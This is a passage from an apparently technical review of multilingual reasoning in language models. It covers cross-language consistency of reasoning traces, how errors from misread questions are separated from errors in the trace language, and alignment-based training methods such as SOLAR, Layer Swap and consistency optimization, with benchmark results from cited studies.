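| English | 2.4% | 1.4% | 9.7% |
| Spanish | 3.1% | 1.4% | 12.3% |
| Ukrainian | 3.6% | 1.3% | 13.9% |
| Arabic | 4.9% | 1.5% | 18.2% |
| Hindi | 6.2% | 1.9% | 21.4% |
| Korean | 10.9% | 7.9% | 22.5% |

These results are less dramatic than the drop of more than half described in the paper's introduction. Inconsistency is about twice as common in languages with non-Latin scripts as in English and Spanish, but in every language most traces support their answers.

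Among correct answers, the rates of unsupportive reasoning in Ukrainian, Arabic and Hindi were all within about half a percentage point of the English rate, so a high rate is not a general feature of non-Latin scripts in this data. Only Korean had a much higher rate, and it did in all six models. This could reflect a real weakness or a problem with translating the Korean traces.

The judge is the weakest part of the study. The researchers kept only the 24 traces on which two human annotators agreed, and the judge chose the same option as the annotators for 15 of them. Because the judge sees the question, it may also rely on its own knowledge when the reasoning is vague. It would then tend to infer the correct option, which would make wrong answers look inconsistent more often.

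Two of the paper's examples show how much depends on the judge. In one, translated from Korean, the trace ends by saying that 40 or 55 percent could be right and that more data is needed, so it clearly doesn't support a single answer. In the other, translated from Ukrainian, the trace rejects option A and argues for option D, but the judge decides that it supports A, so the inconsistency comes from the judge.

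### Telling a different route from an error

Two traces can use the same method and still have a low S. In one SciBench problem, a model has to find the original pressure of a compressed gas. In both the Hindi and Russian traces, it finds the original volume, applies Boyle's law, converts the units and gets 3.38 atmospheres. The traces divide this work into steps differently, and S is only 0.27, although τ is 0.83.

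Ki and colleagues give an example of two traces that solve the same problem by different methods. A farm produces 252 eggs a day and sells them for $2 per dozen, and the question is how much it earns in a week. In the English trace, the model calculates the number of eggs produced in a week, divides by 12 and multiplies by $2. In the Bengali trace, it finds the price of one egg, then the day's income of $42, and multiplies by 7 to get $294. Each step follows from the question and the steps before it, so neither trace contains an error.

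In another of their examples, the English and Chinese traces are similar, but the English one is wrong. Frankie watches 7 hours of television over five days, and the question is how many 30-minute episodes he watched on Wednesday. Both traces set up an equation with this number as x. The Chinese equation includes every day and gives 3. The English equation leaves out the 3.5 hours from Thursday and Friday and gives 10. Rewarding similarity to English would favour the wrong trace here.

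Two traces can also share an error. Claude Opus 4.6 answered no in all seven languages when asked whether Britain's Foreign and Commonwealth Office was a European political agency. The expected answer was yes, but the model took "European political agency" to mean an agency of the European Union or a similar body. S averaged 0.76 across the languages, higher than in most pairs of correct traces.

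Someone therefore has to check the steps against the question and against one another to tell a different route from an error. S can help decide which traces to check first. Sun and colleagues examined 11,401 pairs in which both languages gave the same answer, and in 225 of them that answer was wrong. The quarter of pairs with the lowest S contained 44.0 percent of these shared errors, compared with 28.9 percent for the quarter with the lowest H. A reviewer would still have to read about 29 pairs in the lowest-S quarter for each error found. Harder questions also have lower S even when the answers are right, and after matching for difficulty, S no longer clearly separated right answers from wrong ones.

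Even a real error need not come from the language of the question. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) manually classifies the errors a large Qwen3 reasoning model made on AIME problems in 11 languages. Most were faulty calculations or reasoning steps, and few came from misunderstanding the translated question. The model could make the same kind of mistake in one English run and not in another.

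In lower-resource languages, a difference between traces is more likely to be a failure. Human evaluators in *PluraMath* (2026) found that reasoning in underrepresented languages was less coherent and that most of the models often switched to English. Sun and colleagues' interpretation of low scores as harmless divergence may not apply to Swahili, because all seven languages they studied have large amounts of written text and their filter removed invalid traces.

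## Finding where agreement is lost

Suppose a model answers 11 to the English mango question and 10 to the Swahili one. It may have misread the Swahili question, reasoned badly in the language of the trace, or reached 11 in the trace and then written the wrong number in its answer. A researcher can separate these faults by changing one thing at a time and checking which change restores the answer:

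1. Identify the language of each sentence in the trace.
2. Run all four combinations of English and Swahili as input language and reasoning language.
3. Keep the Swahili question but put an English translation of it at the start of the trace. If the answer becomes correct, the model had probably misread the question.
4. Give the model a finished trace from the other language and let it write only the answer. If a correct trace still leads to a wrong answer, the fault lies in this last step.
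5. Repeat the unchanged run several times. Some wrong answers come right on a second attempt without any help, so only improvements beyond that rate count.

### Which language the trace is in

The language of the answer is a poor indicator of the language of the trace. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Matters* that two larger models, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoned in English whatever the input language but answered in the user's language. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) also notes that models follow instructions about which language to use far more reliably in the answer than in the trace.

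Zhao and colleagues compared two ways of controlling the trace. They either instructed the model to think in the language of the question or started the trace with a short phrase in that language. They then ran a language identifier on every sentence. For Qwen3-14B on MMMLU, a set of exam questions in 15 languages, the Swahili results were:

| Method | Trace sentences in Swahili | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
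| Instruction | 2% | 48% |
| Opening phrase | 96% | 24% |

Almost none of the reasoning was in Swahili, so anyone who relied on the instruction would mistakenly report 48 percent as the accuracy of Swahili reasoning.

The language a model reasons in can also change with the difficulty of the problem. In *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, Shafique and Marchisio (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on PolyMath, a multilingual set of mathematics problems at four levels of difficulty, and told it to reason and answer in the language of the question. On the Swahili problems, its accuracy rose from 4.5 percent at the easiest level to 35.7 percent at the next because it had almost entirely stopped reasoning in Swahili. The share of its reasoning traces in Swahili fell from 89.9 to 1.9 percent between those two levels.

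Discarding the traces in the wrong language would not fix this, because the remaining traces would come mostly from easier problems. It is better to use an opening phrase and report the share of traces in the right language next to every accuracy figure.

### A two-by-two table

Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026), in *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on about 10 billion tokens of reasoning examples per language. Their results fill all four cells for Swahili. The figures are average accuracies over five benchmarks in mathematics, science, general knowledge and code:

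| | English trace | Swahili trace |
|---|---|---|
| English question | 77.00% | 72.43% |
| Swahili question | 70.52% | 66.98% |

Using Swahili for both the question and the trace lowers the score by 10.02 points. To divide this loss between the two, we can calculate the effect of switching each one to Swahili, first with the other in English and then with the other in Swahili. Switching the question loses 6.48 points when the trace is in English and 5.45 when it is in Swahili, an average of about 6. Switching the trace loses 4.57 points when the question is in English and 3.54 when it is in Swahili, an average of about 4.

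The same calculation for the other languages gives:

| Language | Points lost through the question | Points lost through the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Chinese | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| Spanish | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| French | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| German | 1.3 | 3.1 |

In Swahili and Chinese, the language of the question costs more. In the three European languages, the language of the trace does.

These cells come from different models. Lasbordes and colleagues trained one version on English only, one on Swahili questions with English traces, and one on Swahili questions with Swahili traces. Only the right-hand column of the Swahili table compares a model with itself, so the other differences reflect both language and training.

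That effect can be large. On Swahili questions, the English-only version also reasoned in English, but it scored 37.96 percent, compared with 70.52 percent for the version whose training included Swahili questions. If the English-only version were used in the bottom left cell, asking in Swahili would appear to lower the score by 39 points instead of 6.5.

*Beyond Input Understanding* kept the model the same and found a different balance between the effects of question language and trace language. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on medium problems fell from 53.6 percent to 29.2 percent when only the questions were in Swahili or Telugu, and to 2.0 percent when only the traces were. Changing the trace language therefore lowered accuracy about twice as much as changing the question language. The two studies are compatible if training a model to write Swahili traces removes most of the loss from the traces.

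### Evidence for misread questions

*Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* attributes most of the performance gap between languages to models misreading the question. The researchers studied models that reason in English by default. They began each reasoning trace with "I understand the question as", followed by the benchmark's English version of the question. On the easiest PolyMath problems, this raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy in Swahili from 29.3 to 88.0 percent.

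They also checked whether the model had found the right answer and then lost it while writing the response. Taking the answer from the trace instead of the response gave 31.7 percent, and doing this with the translation in place gave 90.1 percent. The model's best language was English, at 96.5 percent, so the gap to explain was 67.2 points. The researchers divided it by averaging the gain from each change with and without the other:

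understanding = ½ × [(88.0 − 29.3) + (90.1 − 31.7)] = 58.55

writing the answer = ½ × [(31.7 − 29.3) + (90.1 − 88.0)] = 2.25

reasoning = 67.2 − 58.55 − 2.25 = 6.4

Misread questions account for 87 percent of the gap in Swahili but only about 22 percent in German (1.85 of 8.5 points). The share attributed to reasoning is whatever remains after subtracting the other two causes, so it also includes noise.

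Other evidence in the study supports this. Across five models and ten languages, the quality of a model's translations into English correlated at 0.951 with its accuracy relative to its best language. But the models reasoned only in English, so the study can't show how much reasoning in Swahili would have reduced accuracy.

If misreading is the problem, a system could translate only the questions that the model misreads. The researchers labelled a question as misread if the model failed it without the translation but solved it with it. They then trained a small network to predict this label from the last-layer hidden state at the end of the trace. The network's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on misread and understood questions, was 85.5 percent. Guessing based only on how often the model misread questions in each language reached 66.2 percent, so the hidden state contains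 information about the particular question as well as its language.

When the network flagged a question, the researchers added a translation by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and ran the model again. They translated only 19.3 percent of the questions, but average accuracy rose from 81.1 to 88.0 percent, close to the 89.4 percent reached by translating all of them. The share translated was low because the network rarely flagged questions in some languages, though it flagged 86.4 percent of those in Swahili. On MMLU-ProX-Lite, selective translation achieved less than half the gain from full translation.

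### Evidence for weak reasoning in the trace language

Barua, Eisape and colleagues (2025), in *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages*, changed the question first and then the trace. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 20,000 English traces and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. With English throughout, it scored 94.6 percent. In other languages, the results included:

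| Language of the question | English trace | Trace in the same language |
|---|---|---|
| French | 94.4% | 89.2% |
| Japanese | 93.2% | 77.6% |
| Telugu | 90.2% | 30.0% |
| Swahili | 71.4% | 21.2% |

Telugu is the clearest example of accuracy lost in the reasoning rather than in understanding the question. The model solved 90 percent of the Telugu questions when it reasoned in English, but its accuracy fell by 60 points when it had to reason in Telugu. In Swahili, changing the language of the questions and changing the language of the reasoning each lowered accuracy substantially.

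Larger DeepSeek-R1 models did better on questions in most languages. But even at 32 billion parameters, switching from English reasoning traces to traces in the language of the question lowered accuracy on AIME by 28.8 percent on average.

Comparing two older models separates reading from reasoning more clearly. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is Qwen2.5-7B with further training on English and Chinese mathematics. Barua and colleagues fine-tuned both in the same way. On French questions with English reasoning traces, the math model scored 90.6 percent and the original 89.6 percent. With French traces, the math model scored only 21.2 percent, while the original scored 67.2 percent. The math model could still read French as well as the original, so a failure to understand the questions can't explain its much lower score with French traces.

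This weakness is partly due to training, since Barua and colleagues had fine-tuned these models only on English traces. After the much larger training runs of Lasbordes and colleagues, traces in the language of the question lowered scores by only 1.9 to 3.5 points on average, though Swahili traces still lowered AIME scores by 12 points.

The difficulty of the questions also matters. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (Saji, Dabre and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning traces in English with traces in the language of the question, and found that the advantage of English was much larger on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 expert-level science questions, than on MGSM.

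Even so, reasoning in English introduced translation errors. Saji and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to estimate what share of the wrong answers came from a mistranslation that reasoning in the original language would have avoided. The estimates were 77 percent for low-resource languages and 30 percent for high-resource ones on MGSM, and 33 to 44 percent on GPQA Diamond. These figures are rough because they depend on a guess about what the original-language trace would have contained. They suggest that switching to English traces often replaces reasoning errors with translation errors.

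*Beyond Input Understanding* gives an example of weak execution in which the question is in English and the trace is in Swahili. The model never works out the price after a discount, calculates tax on the original price, and then repeats itself without giving an answer. The researchers compared such traces with graphs of the intermediate results that a correct solution needs. Traces in low-resource languages established fewer of these results and more often broke the links between them.

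### When the reasoning language changes a judgement

Moral dilemmas have no answer key, so researchers can only test which change makes the verdicts agree. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) tested nine models on dilemmas in all four combinations of English and Chinese input and reasoning. In one dilemma, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. One model's verdict condemned the parents in English and supported them in Chinese.

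For each model, the researchers measured how far the share of "acted wrongly" verdicts moved when they changed only one of the two languages:

| Source of dilemmas | Change of reasoning language | Change of input language |
|---|---|---|
| 847 posts from an English-language Reddit forum | 7.16 points | 3.46 points |
| 1,048 scenarios from a Chinese benchmark | 6.88 points | 3.34 points |

The reasoning language thus moved the overall share about twice as far as the input language did, but in every model it reversed at most 1.2 times as many verdicts. On the Chinese dilemmas, it reversed less than 0.8 times as many in four models.

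Both results can hold if changing the reasoning language pushes verdicts in one direction more consistently than changing the input language does. Suppose changing the reasoning language makes 10 verdicts more lenient and 3 harsher, while changing the input language makes 8 more lenient and 5 harsher. Each change reverses 13 verdicts, but the net shift toward leniency is 7 for the reasoning language and 3 for the input language. The number of reversals matters more for agreement on individual dilemmas, and by that measure the reasoning language and the input language have similar effects.

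Some models also did not follow the instruction to reason in English about a Chinese dilemma. When Li and colleagues kept only the models that mostly followed it, the ratio on the Chinese dilemmas fell from about 2.1 to 1.6. Length may also be a cause, since the Chinese traces were about a quarter as long as the English ones and shorter explanations tended to come with lenient verdicts.

### Swapping the traces

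Zhao and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model traces that it had written for the same MGSM problems in another language. The model then wrote only the final answer:

| | English question | Swahili question |
|---|---|---|
| Trace from the English run | 86% | 85% |
| Trace from the Swahili run | 33% | 26% |

When the model is given an English trace, the language of the question hardly matters. That trace came from the English question, so it contains a correct reading of the problem and usually the answer, and the model could succeed without understanding the Swahili question. Because the swap replaces both reading and reasoning, it mainly rules out the last step, answering from the trace, as the cause of the Swahili errors.

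The last step does seem to fail in German. German questions with English traces reached only 70 percent, well below the Swahili figure, and German questions did worse than English ones whatever language the trace was in. The cause could simply be how the model formats its answers.

Two further swaps narrow down the cause of the Swahili errors. In one, Zhao and colleagues machine-translated the Swahili traces into English, which raised accuracy by only 2 points with either question. The errors therefore came mostly from the content of the traces, not from difficulty reading Swahili reasoning.

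In the other, they used traces from runs in which they had only instructed the model to think in Swahili. These gave 32 percent with English questions, about the same as traces actually in Swahili. On MMMLU, this model wrote only 8 percent of its sentences in Swahili after the same instruction. If it behaved similarly on MGSM, most of these traces were in English and still failed, which suggests that the model misread the questions.

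Swapping traces is informative only if the model uses them. To test whether it does, Zhao and colleagues changed a number in the last sentence of each trace and counted how often the model repeated the wrong number as its answer. The 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model did so in 12 percent of English cases and 60 percent of Swahili ones. Qwen3-14B did so in 7 percent of English cases and 10 percent of Swahili ones.

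Despite that result, Qwen3-14B did rely on its traces, though not on the final number. When the researchers removed the last third of each English trace, its accuracy fell by 75 points. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the model had seen the problems in training. Researchers should therefore run both tests before drawing conclusions from a swap.

### Exchanging the middle layers

Layer Swap changes the model's weights directly. Lasbordes and colleagues first compared how fine-tuning in each of six languages had changed the weights of Qwen3-8B-Base. The changes were most similar in layers 13 to 22 of 36, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.6 between languages. The researchers then copied these ten layers from the English version into each of the others, without further training.

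The swap raised average accuracy in Swahili from 66.98 to 69.09 percent, closing 60 percent of the gap to the version that reasons in English about Swahili questions. It closed all of the corresponding gap in Spanish, 89 percent in French, 83 percent in German and 27 percent in Chinese. Nearly all reasoning traces stayed in the intended language.

The results depended on which layers were copied and which version they came from. In Chinese, copying all ten made about 60 percent of the traces switch to English partway through, so the researchers copied only layers 13 to 20. The French version gained nothing from the middle layers of the German or Chinese version. The benefit seems to come from stronger reasoning in the English layers, which work even when the layers around them handle input and output in another language.

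Tran, Vu and colleagues (2025) argue against a fully shared core in *Disentangling Language Understanding and Reasoning Structures in Cross-lingual Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. When they switched off neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that are active mainly for one language, accuracy on MGSM fell by 7.6 points in Japanese, 7.3 in French and 1.6 in English. Switching off random neurons changed accuracy by about 1 point at most.

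Tran and colleagues interpret these as reasoning neurons because the words read from the hidden states of the model's middle layers tend to be English, so the model should already have understood the question by that point. But Bayazit and colleagues found this method unreliable for identifying a model's working language. The neurons may instead help the model read or write Japanese.

Layer Swap reduces the performance lost by reasoning in a language other than English, but the percentages above leave out the performance lost by reading the question in that language. After the swap, the Swahili version was still almost 8 points below the English version on English questions. Lasbordes and colleagues also gave each version its benchmarks in English while it still reasoned in its own language. The Swahili version gained 5.45 points, although its fine-tuning had included no English, while the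 German, French and Spanish versions gained between 1.3 and 1.4 points each. They conclude that understanding the question remains a primary bottleneck. Some of the Swahili gain may come from avoiding flaws in the translated benchmarks.

### How a misreading survives a perfect score

The diagnoses conflict less than they seem to because each study varied a different part of the process. Supplying a translation of the question while the model reasons in English can reveal only failures to understand the question, while changing the reasoning trace but not the question reveals mostly reasoning failures. In high-resource languages, the models usually understand the question well, and more of the loss comes from the reasoning trace. In Swahili, both contribute, and training can change which contributes more.

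A misread question can still pass the retrieval test, because the other candidates are usually about something else.

*Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* includes a Swahili problem about oranges in which Qwen3-4B calls the wording confusing and then ignores the condition that one orange is bad. Suppose that the first two coordinates of an invented vector stand for the subject of a question and the third for the bad orange:

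| Question | Vector | Cosine with the Swahili question |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili question, as the model reads it | (10, 0, 0) | – |
| Its English translation | (10, 0, 1) | 0.995 |
| English question on another subject | (0, 10, 1) | 0 |
| The translation without the bad orange | (10, 0, 0) | 1 |

With only the first two English questions as candidates, retrieval succeeds even though the model has lost the condition the answer depends on. If every question in the test set were like this one, the retrieval score would be 100 percent, yet every answer could be wrong. Adding the last candidate makes retrieval fail, because the Swahili vector is closer to that question, which matches the model's misreading, than to the correct translation.

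A model may fail this harder test even when it has read the question correctly, because pooling can hide the detail. As a second check, a researcher can take the questions that passed ordinary retrieval but were answered wrongly, give the model their English translations, and compare how many it then answers correctly with how many it gets right by retrying without the translation.

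## Training a model to agree across languages

If similar representations of a question and its translation were enough to produce similar reasoning, training a model to make those representations more similar should also make its answers agree across languages. Training experiments test this more directly than correlations do, because researchers change the similarity themselves. The test is fair only if a comparison model trains on the same data without an objective that rewards agreement.

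Training can pull together the questions, the middle-layer hidden states, the reasoning traces or the final answers, and the results differ.

### Translating the questions

In *Question Translation Training for Better Multilingual Reasoning*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 first to translate mathematics questions from nine languages into English, and then to solve problems using 395,000 English examples. Neither stage included solutions in languages other than English. Average MGSM accuracy outside English was 47.6 percent, compared with 35.4 percent for a model trained only on the second stage. Accuracy rose from 5.2 to 40.4 percent in Swahili, and from 54.0 to 54.8 percent in German.

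To control for extra data, the study also trained the model to translate the same questions in the opposite direction, out of English. This version reached only 36.2 percent, so exposure to the questions in those languages can't explain the gain. Training it to translate general sentences into English didn't help much either (36.3 percent). The gain came from practice in translating this kind of question into English.

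That supports the view that misread questions caused many of the errors, at least in a model that could barely solve a Swahili problem. It is weaker evidence about representation alignment, because Zhu and colleagues compared answers rather than hidden states, and the trained model usually reasoned in English whatever the input language. The model scored 46.6 percent when told to translate each question first, about the same as when it answered directly. It may have learned to translate without writing the translation down.

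### Aligning the middle layers

Liu and Niehues trained the hidden states themselves. Their method alternates between steps on the task and steps on parallel sentences. For a sentence s and its translation t, the alignment loss at the middle layer is

loss = −log [exp(cos(s, t) / T) / Σ exp(cos(s, v) / T)], summed over all candidates v in the batch

where s, t and v stand for averaged hidden states, and the temperature T sets how much the closest wrong candidates matter. This is a smooth version of the retrieval test. In the earlier table of cosines, it would push Swahili question 2 towards its translation and away from English question 4.

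The main task was slot filling, in which the model extracts details such as a time or a place from a command. The models learned it in five languages, and the researchers tested them in 15 others, including five that they had aligned with English:

| Model and training | Retrieval accuracy | F1, 15 other languages | F1, the 5 aligned languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, task only | 39.4% | 60.2 | 51.7 |
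| Llama 3, task and alignment | 73.2% | 61.7 | 55.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, task only | 20.9% | 53.5 | 41.6 |
| Qwen 2.5, task and alignment | 20.5% | 55.3 | 46.5 |

The gain in average retrieval accuracy was a poor predictor of the gain in task performance. Retrieval accuracy nearly doubled in Llama and did not rise in Qwen, yet F1 rose by similar amounts, 1.5 points in Llama and 1.8 in Qwen. The retrieval average covers all layers and all pairs among 20 languages, so it could hide a better match between the aligned languages and English.

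The choice of layer to align mattered in a similar way. Aligning Llama's top layer mainly improved retrieval at that layer, whereas aligning the middle improved it through much of the network. Aligning the top layer still gave a slightly higher F1 in the 15 languages, at 62.0, but the gains were less even. Aligning layer 8 lowered F1 to 58.0, below the score from training on the task alone.

### How SOLAR aligns reasoning traces

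Slot filling requires no chain of reasoning. SOLAR, the method that He and colleagues propose, applies the pressure to the reasoning trace and the response that follows it. It works with *soft tokens*, which are averages of the tokens the model considers likely at each position:

1. The model reads a question and a reference response, once in English and once in, say, Swahili. At each position of the response it predicts the next token, but it always continues from the reference text instead of its own prediction.
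2. At each position t, the method keeps the 30 most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. The soft token is the average of their embeddings E(v), weighted by these probabilities:

   eₜ = Σ p(v) × E(v)

3. The soft tokens of the whole response, without the question, are averaged into one vector for each language, ē.
4. The alignment loss is 1 − cos(ē for Swahili, ē for English).
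5. The total loss for the Swahili example is the ordinary prediction loss plus λ times the alignment loss. The main experiments use λ = 0.5.

The English vector is a fixed target in step 4, so the alignment loss pulls Swahili towards English and never the reverse. English examples have only the ordinary loss.

Suppose both runs on the mango question have reached the word for six. Let the embeddings be (0, 2) for "sita", the Swahili word, (2, 2) for "6" and (2, 0) for "six". Their probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the Swahili run, and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 in the English run. If we compare only the most probable tokens, the vectors are (0, 2) and (2, 0), with a cosine of 0. The soft tokens are (0.8, 1.8) and (1.8, 0.8), with a cosine of 0.74. Their cosine is higher because they also include the 0.3 probability that both runs give to "6" and the 0.1 that each gives to the other language's word.

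The training data, M-s1k, contains 1,000 difficult problems with long reasoning traces. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash translated them from English into nine other languages, including Swahili and Telugu, making 10,000 examples with the English originals. The test benchmarks were MGSM, the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025, and GPQA Diamond, in the seven languages they share with the training data.

### What SOLAR adds to ordinary fine-tuning

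For Qwen3-4B, the averages over the four benchmarks were:

| Training | Accuracy | Correct in both English and the other language |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.92% | 31.34% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on M-s1k | 45.67% | 37.76% |
| The same with middle-layer alignment | 46.29% | 38.98% |
| The same with SOLAR | 48.25% | 41.51% |

The middle-layer method adapts Liu and Niehues's method to train the whole model. It improved on ordinary fine-tuning by 0.62 points, while SOLAR improved on it by 2.58 points.

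Most of SOLAR's improvement over the base model came from the data, since ordinary fine-tuning accounts for 6.75 of the 9.33 points. In Swahili, MGSM accuracy rose from 29.0 percent to 47.2 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 53.5 with SOLAR, so comparing SOLAR only with the base model would make the effect of alignment look about four times as large as it was. Some of the gain from the data may not reflect better reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, which has four options per question, the base model scored below the 25 percent expected from guessing in Japanese, Swahili and Telugu. It probably often failed to give a valid answer, and fine-tuning would have corrected that.

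The last column of the table counts only shared correct answers, so it rises whenever accuracy does. A better measure of agreement is the share of correct non-English answers that the model also got right in English. Calculated from the published averages, this share was 76 percent with ordinary fine-tuning and 79 percent with SOLAR on AIME 2024, 77 and 81 percent on AIME 2025, and 80 and 84 percent on GPQA Diamond. English accuracy differed by less than a percentage point on each benchmark. SOLAR therefore seems to have increased agreement slightly more than better accuracy in the other languages would explain.

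He and colleagues chose λ using the same four benchmarks they used for evaluation, without separate validation questions, so the 4B results are somewhat optimistic. They then used the same settings on Qwen3-8B, where average accuracy was 63.28 percent before training, 68.65 percent with ordinary fine-tuning and 70.21 percent with SOLAR. The 1.56-point gain over ordinary fine-tuning on this model is a safer estimate of SOLAR's benefit.

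### Which part of the response matters

The most informative experiment changes which tokens go into the average. Averaging only the final answer's tokens gave 45.95 percent accuracy, barely above ordinary fine-tuning. Aligning individual steps gave 47.31 percent and aligning the whole response gave 48.25 percent, so the useful signal is in the reasoning.

This result doesn't mean that agreement on answers is unimportant. The model predicts the answer after reading a complete reference trace, and the answer is often the same number in both languages. Its predictions in the two languages are therefore likely to match already, which leaves the alignment loss little to correct.

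The choice of vector also affects the results. Aligning the averaged final-layer hidden states of the response gave 46.09 percent, and aligning the embeddings of the single most probable tokens gave 46.00. On MGSM, aligning the raw probabilities reduced accuracy from the base model's 74.01 percent to 60.27. One likely reason is that Swahili and English responses mostly use different tokens, so their probability vectors can match only if the model assigns more probability to words from the wrong language.

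A further experiment replaced English as the pivot with Chinese or French. MGSM accuracy was 78.27 percent with English, 74.50 with Chinese and 72.87 with French, compared with 76.25 for ordinary fine-tuning. Since only English improved on ordinary fine-tuning, the model seems to benefit from imitating its own predictions in its strongest language, rather than from agreement between languages in general. SOLAR therefore resembles a transfer of skill from English more than a search for what the languages share.

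When He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the same questions but paired each question with its English trace, making the reasoning text identical across languages, MGSM accuracy fell to 65.29 percent. This conflicts with an earlier finding by Lasbordes and colleagues that English traces improved performance on Swahili questions. But Lasbordes and colleagues trained a base model on far more data, so the two results are hardly comparable.

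### Similarity by layer after training

He and colleagues also measured the average cosine similarity between parallel MGSM problems before and after training:

| Training | 4B, layer 1 | 4B, middle | 4B, last | 8B, layer 1 | 8B, middle | 8B, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.23 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| SOLAR | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.76 |

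As in the measurements of untrained models, each vector averages over the question and the correct final answer, with no reasoning in between. The alignment loss applied only to responses, so its effect must have spread to text that the loss never covered. But the table can't show whether the model's states stay similar while it reasons.

Nearly all the change is at the last layer, as expected, since SOLAR trains an average based on the next-token probabilities. Accuracy rose while the middle-layer similarity between translated questions hardly changed. However, raw cosines of 0.94 and above leave little room to rise, and a retrieval test with near-copies of each question might have shown an improvement.

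The languages also remained clearly separated, although the silhouette score at the last layer fell from 0.89 to 0.77 in the 4B model and from 0.87 to 0.77 in the 8B model. SOLAR did not achieve its similarity by switching to English. The untrained 8B model reasoned almost entirely in English on Japanese, Thai and Telugu MGSM problems. After either kind of training, of the tokens in Latin script or the question's script, more than 97 percent were in the latter.

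### Rewarding the same final answer

Reinforcement learning can reward agreement on answers without prescribing the reasoning. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2026), in *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models*, start from 1,000 English questions and have the model translate them itself. It then writes 32 responses per question in each language. A response with final answer y earns the reward

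R(y) = log q(y)

where q(y) is the share of responses, averaged over all languages, that end in y. Nobody tells the model which answer is correct.

Suppose the model answers the mango question with 11 in 28 of 32 English responses and 8 of 32 Swahili responses, and with 10 in the rest. Across both languages, q is 0.56 for 11 and 0.44 for 10, so a Swahili response ending in 11 earns more than one ending in 10. If the reward used only the Swahili responses, 10 would earn more, and training would strengthen the mistake.

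The comparison between these two rewards works as a control for the extra training. Average MGSM accuracy for two Qwen2.5 models rose by:

| Answers that define the reward | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Same language only | 5.6 points | 4.6 points |
| English | 7.3 points | 16.8 points |
| All languages | 7.8 points | 15.4 points |

The smaller model improved mostly by becoming more consistent within each language. The larger one improved mainly through agreement across languages, and English alone was the better target for it. The method can also fail where the model is weak. Swahili accuracy fell from 19.8 to 17.6 percent in the 7B model, although it rose from 40.4 to 49.6 percent in a 14B model.

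Two details make the large gains harder to interpret. Before training, the 7B model solved 40.2 percent of the Spanish problems and 37.4 percent of the Russian ones, less than the 1.5B model's 48.8 and 46.5. A larger model of the same family is probably not worse at these problems, so part of the gain may come from learning to present answers in a form the scorer accepts. Elhady and colleagues also fine-tuned the 14B model on English reasoning alone, with no reward for agreement. This version gained 20.4 points, compared with 21.7 for their method, though it reasoned in English first and used about three times as many tokens.

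Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, change the probabilities of answers directly. If translation between the two languages is exact, their method, direct consistency optimization, aims for

new P(answer | Swahili question) ∝ old P(answer | Swahili question) × old P(answer | English question)^β

and the corresponding formula for English. The strength β can differ between languages, which lets a researcher move Swahili further towards English than English towards Swahili. With β = 1, suppose the old probabilities of 11 and 10 are 0.4 and 0.6 in Swahili, and 0.9 and 0.1 in English. The products are 0.36 and 0.06, so both languages end up giving 11 a probability of 86 percent.

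On MMMLU, the set of multilingual exam questions, agreement and accuracy did not rise together. The table shows changes in points from each base model, after training on questions with human-annotated answers:

| Training | Qwen2.5-14B, consistency | Qwen2.5-14B, non-English accuracy | Gemma 3 12B, consistency | Gemma 3 12B, non-English accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | +0.6 | +6.7 | +0.6 | +1.6 |
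| Preference training (DPO) | +12.3 | +13.9 | +6.5 | +3.4 |
| Direct consistency optimization | +13.1 | +13.5 | +10.2 | +2.9 |

Ordinary fine-tuning made Qwen more accurate but hardly changed its consistency. Preference training teaches a model to favour the better of two responses. In Gemma, consistency optimization produced much more agreement than preference training, but slightly lower accuracy. A version of consistency optimization that needs no annotated answers raised Aya-Expanse-8B's consistency by 5.3 points but its accuracy by only 0.5. Developers can therefore train for agreement directly, though this may add few correct answers. Accuracy can also rise without training for agreement, as it did with code-switched training and Layer Swap.

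### An encoder study in which alignment fails to transfer

Veitsman, Liu and Schütze (2026), in *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*, separated the effects of alignment and extra text more carefully. They trained XLM-R, an encoder with 270 million parameters, on four language pairs, three of which pair Kazakh with a language other than German. They used every combination of three objectives. One aligns whole sentences, another aligns tokens, and the third only predicts hidden words in the same parallel text, so the model sees the data without being explicitly trained to align it.

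The researchers then taught each model two tasks in English and tested it in nine other languages. The tasks were to classify a sentence by topic and to label each word's part of speech. When they froze the encoder and trained only a final classification layer, accuracy changed as follows compared with the original XLM-R:

| Training before the task | Topic | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden words only | −4 to +2 points | +6 to +10 points |
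| Sentence alignment only | +10 to +15 points | +1 to +4 points |
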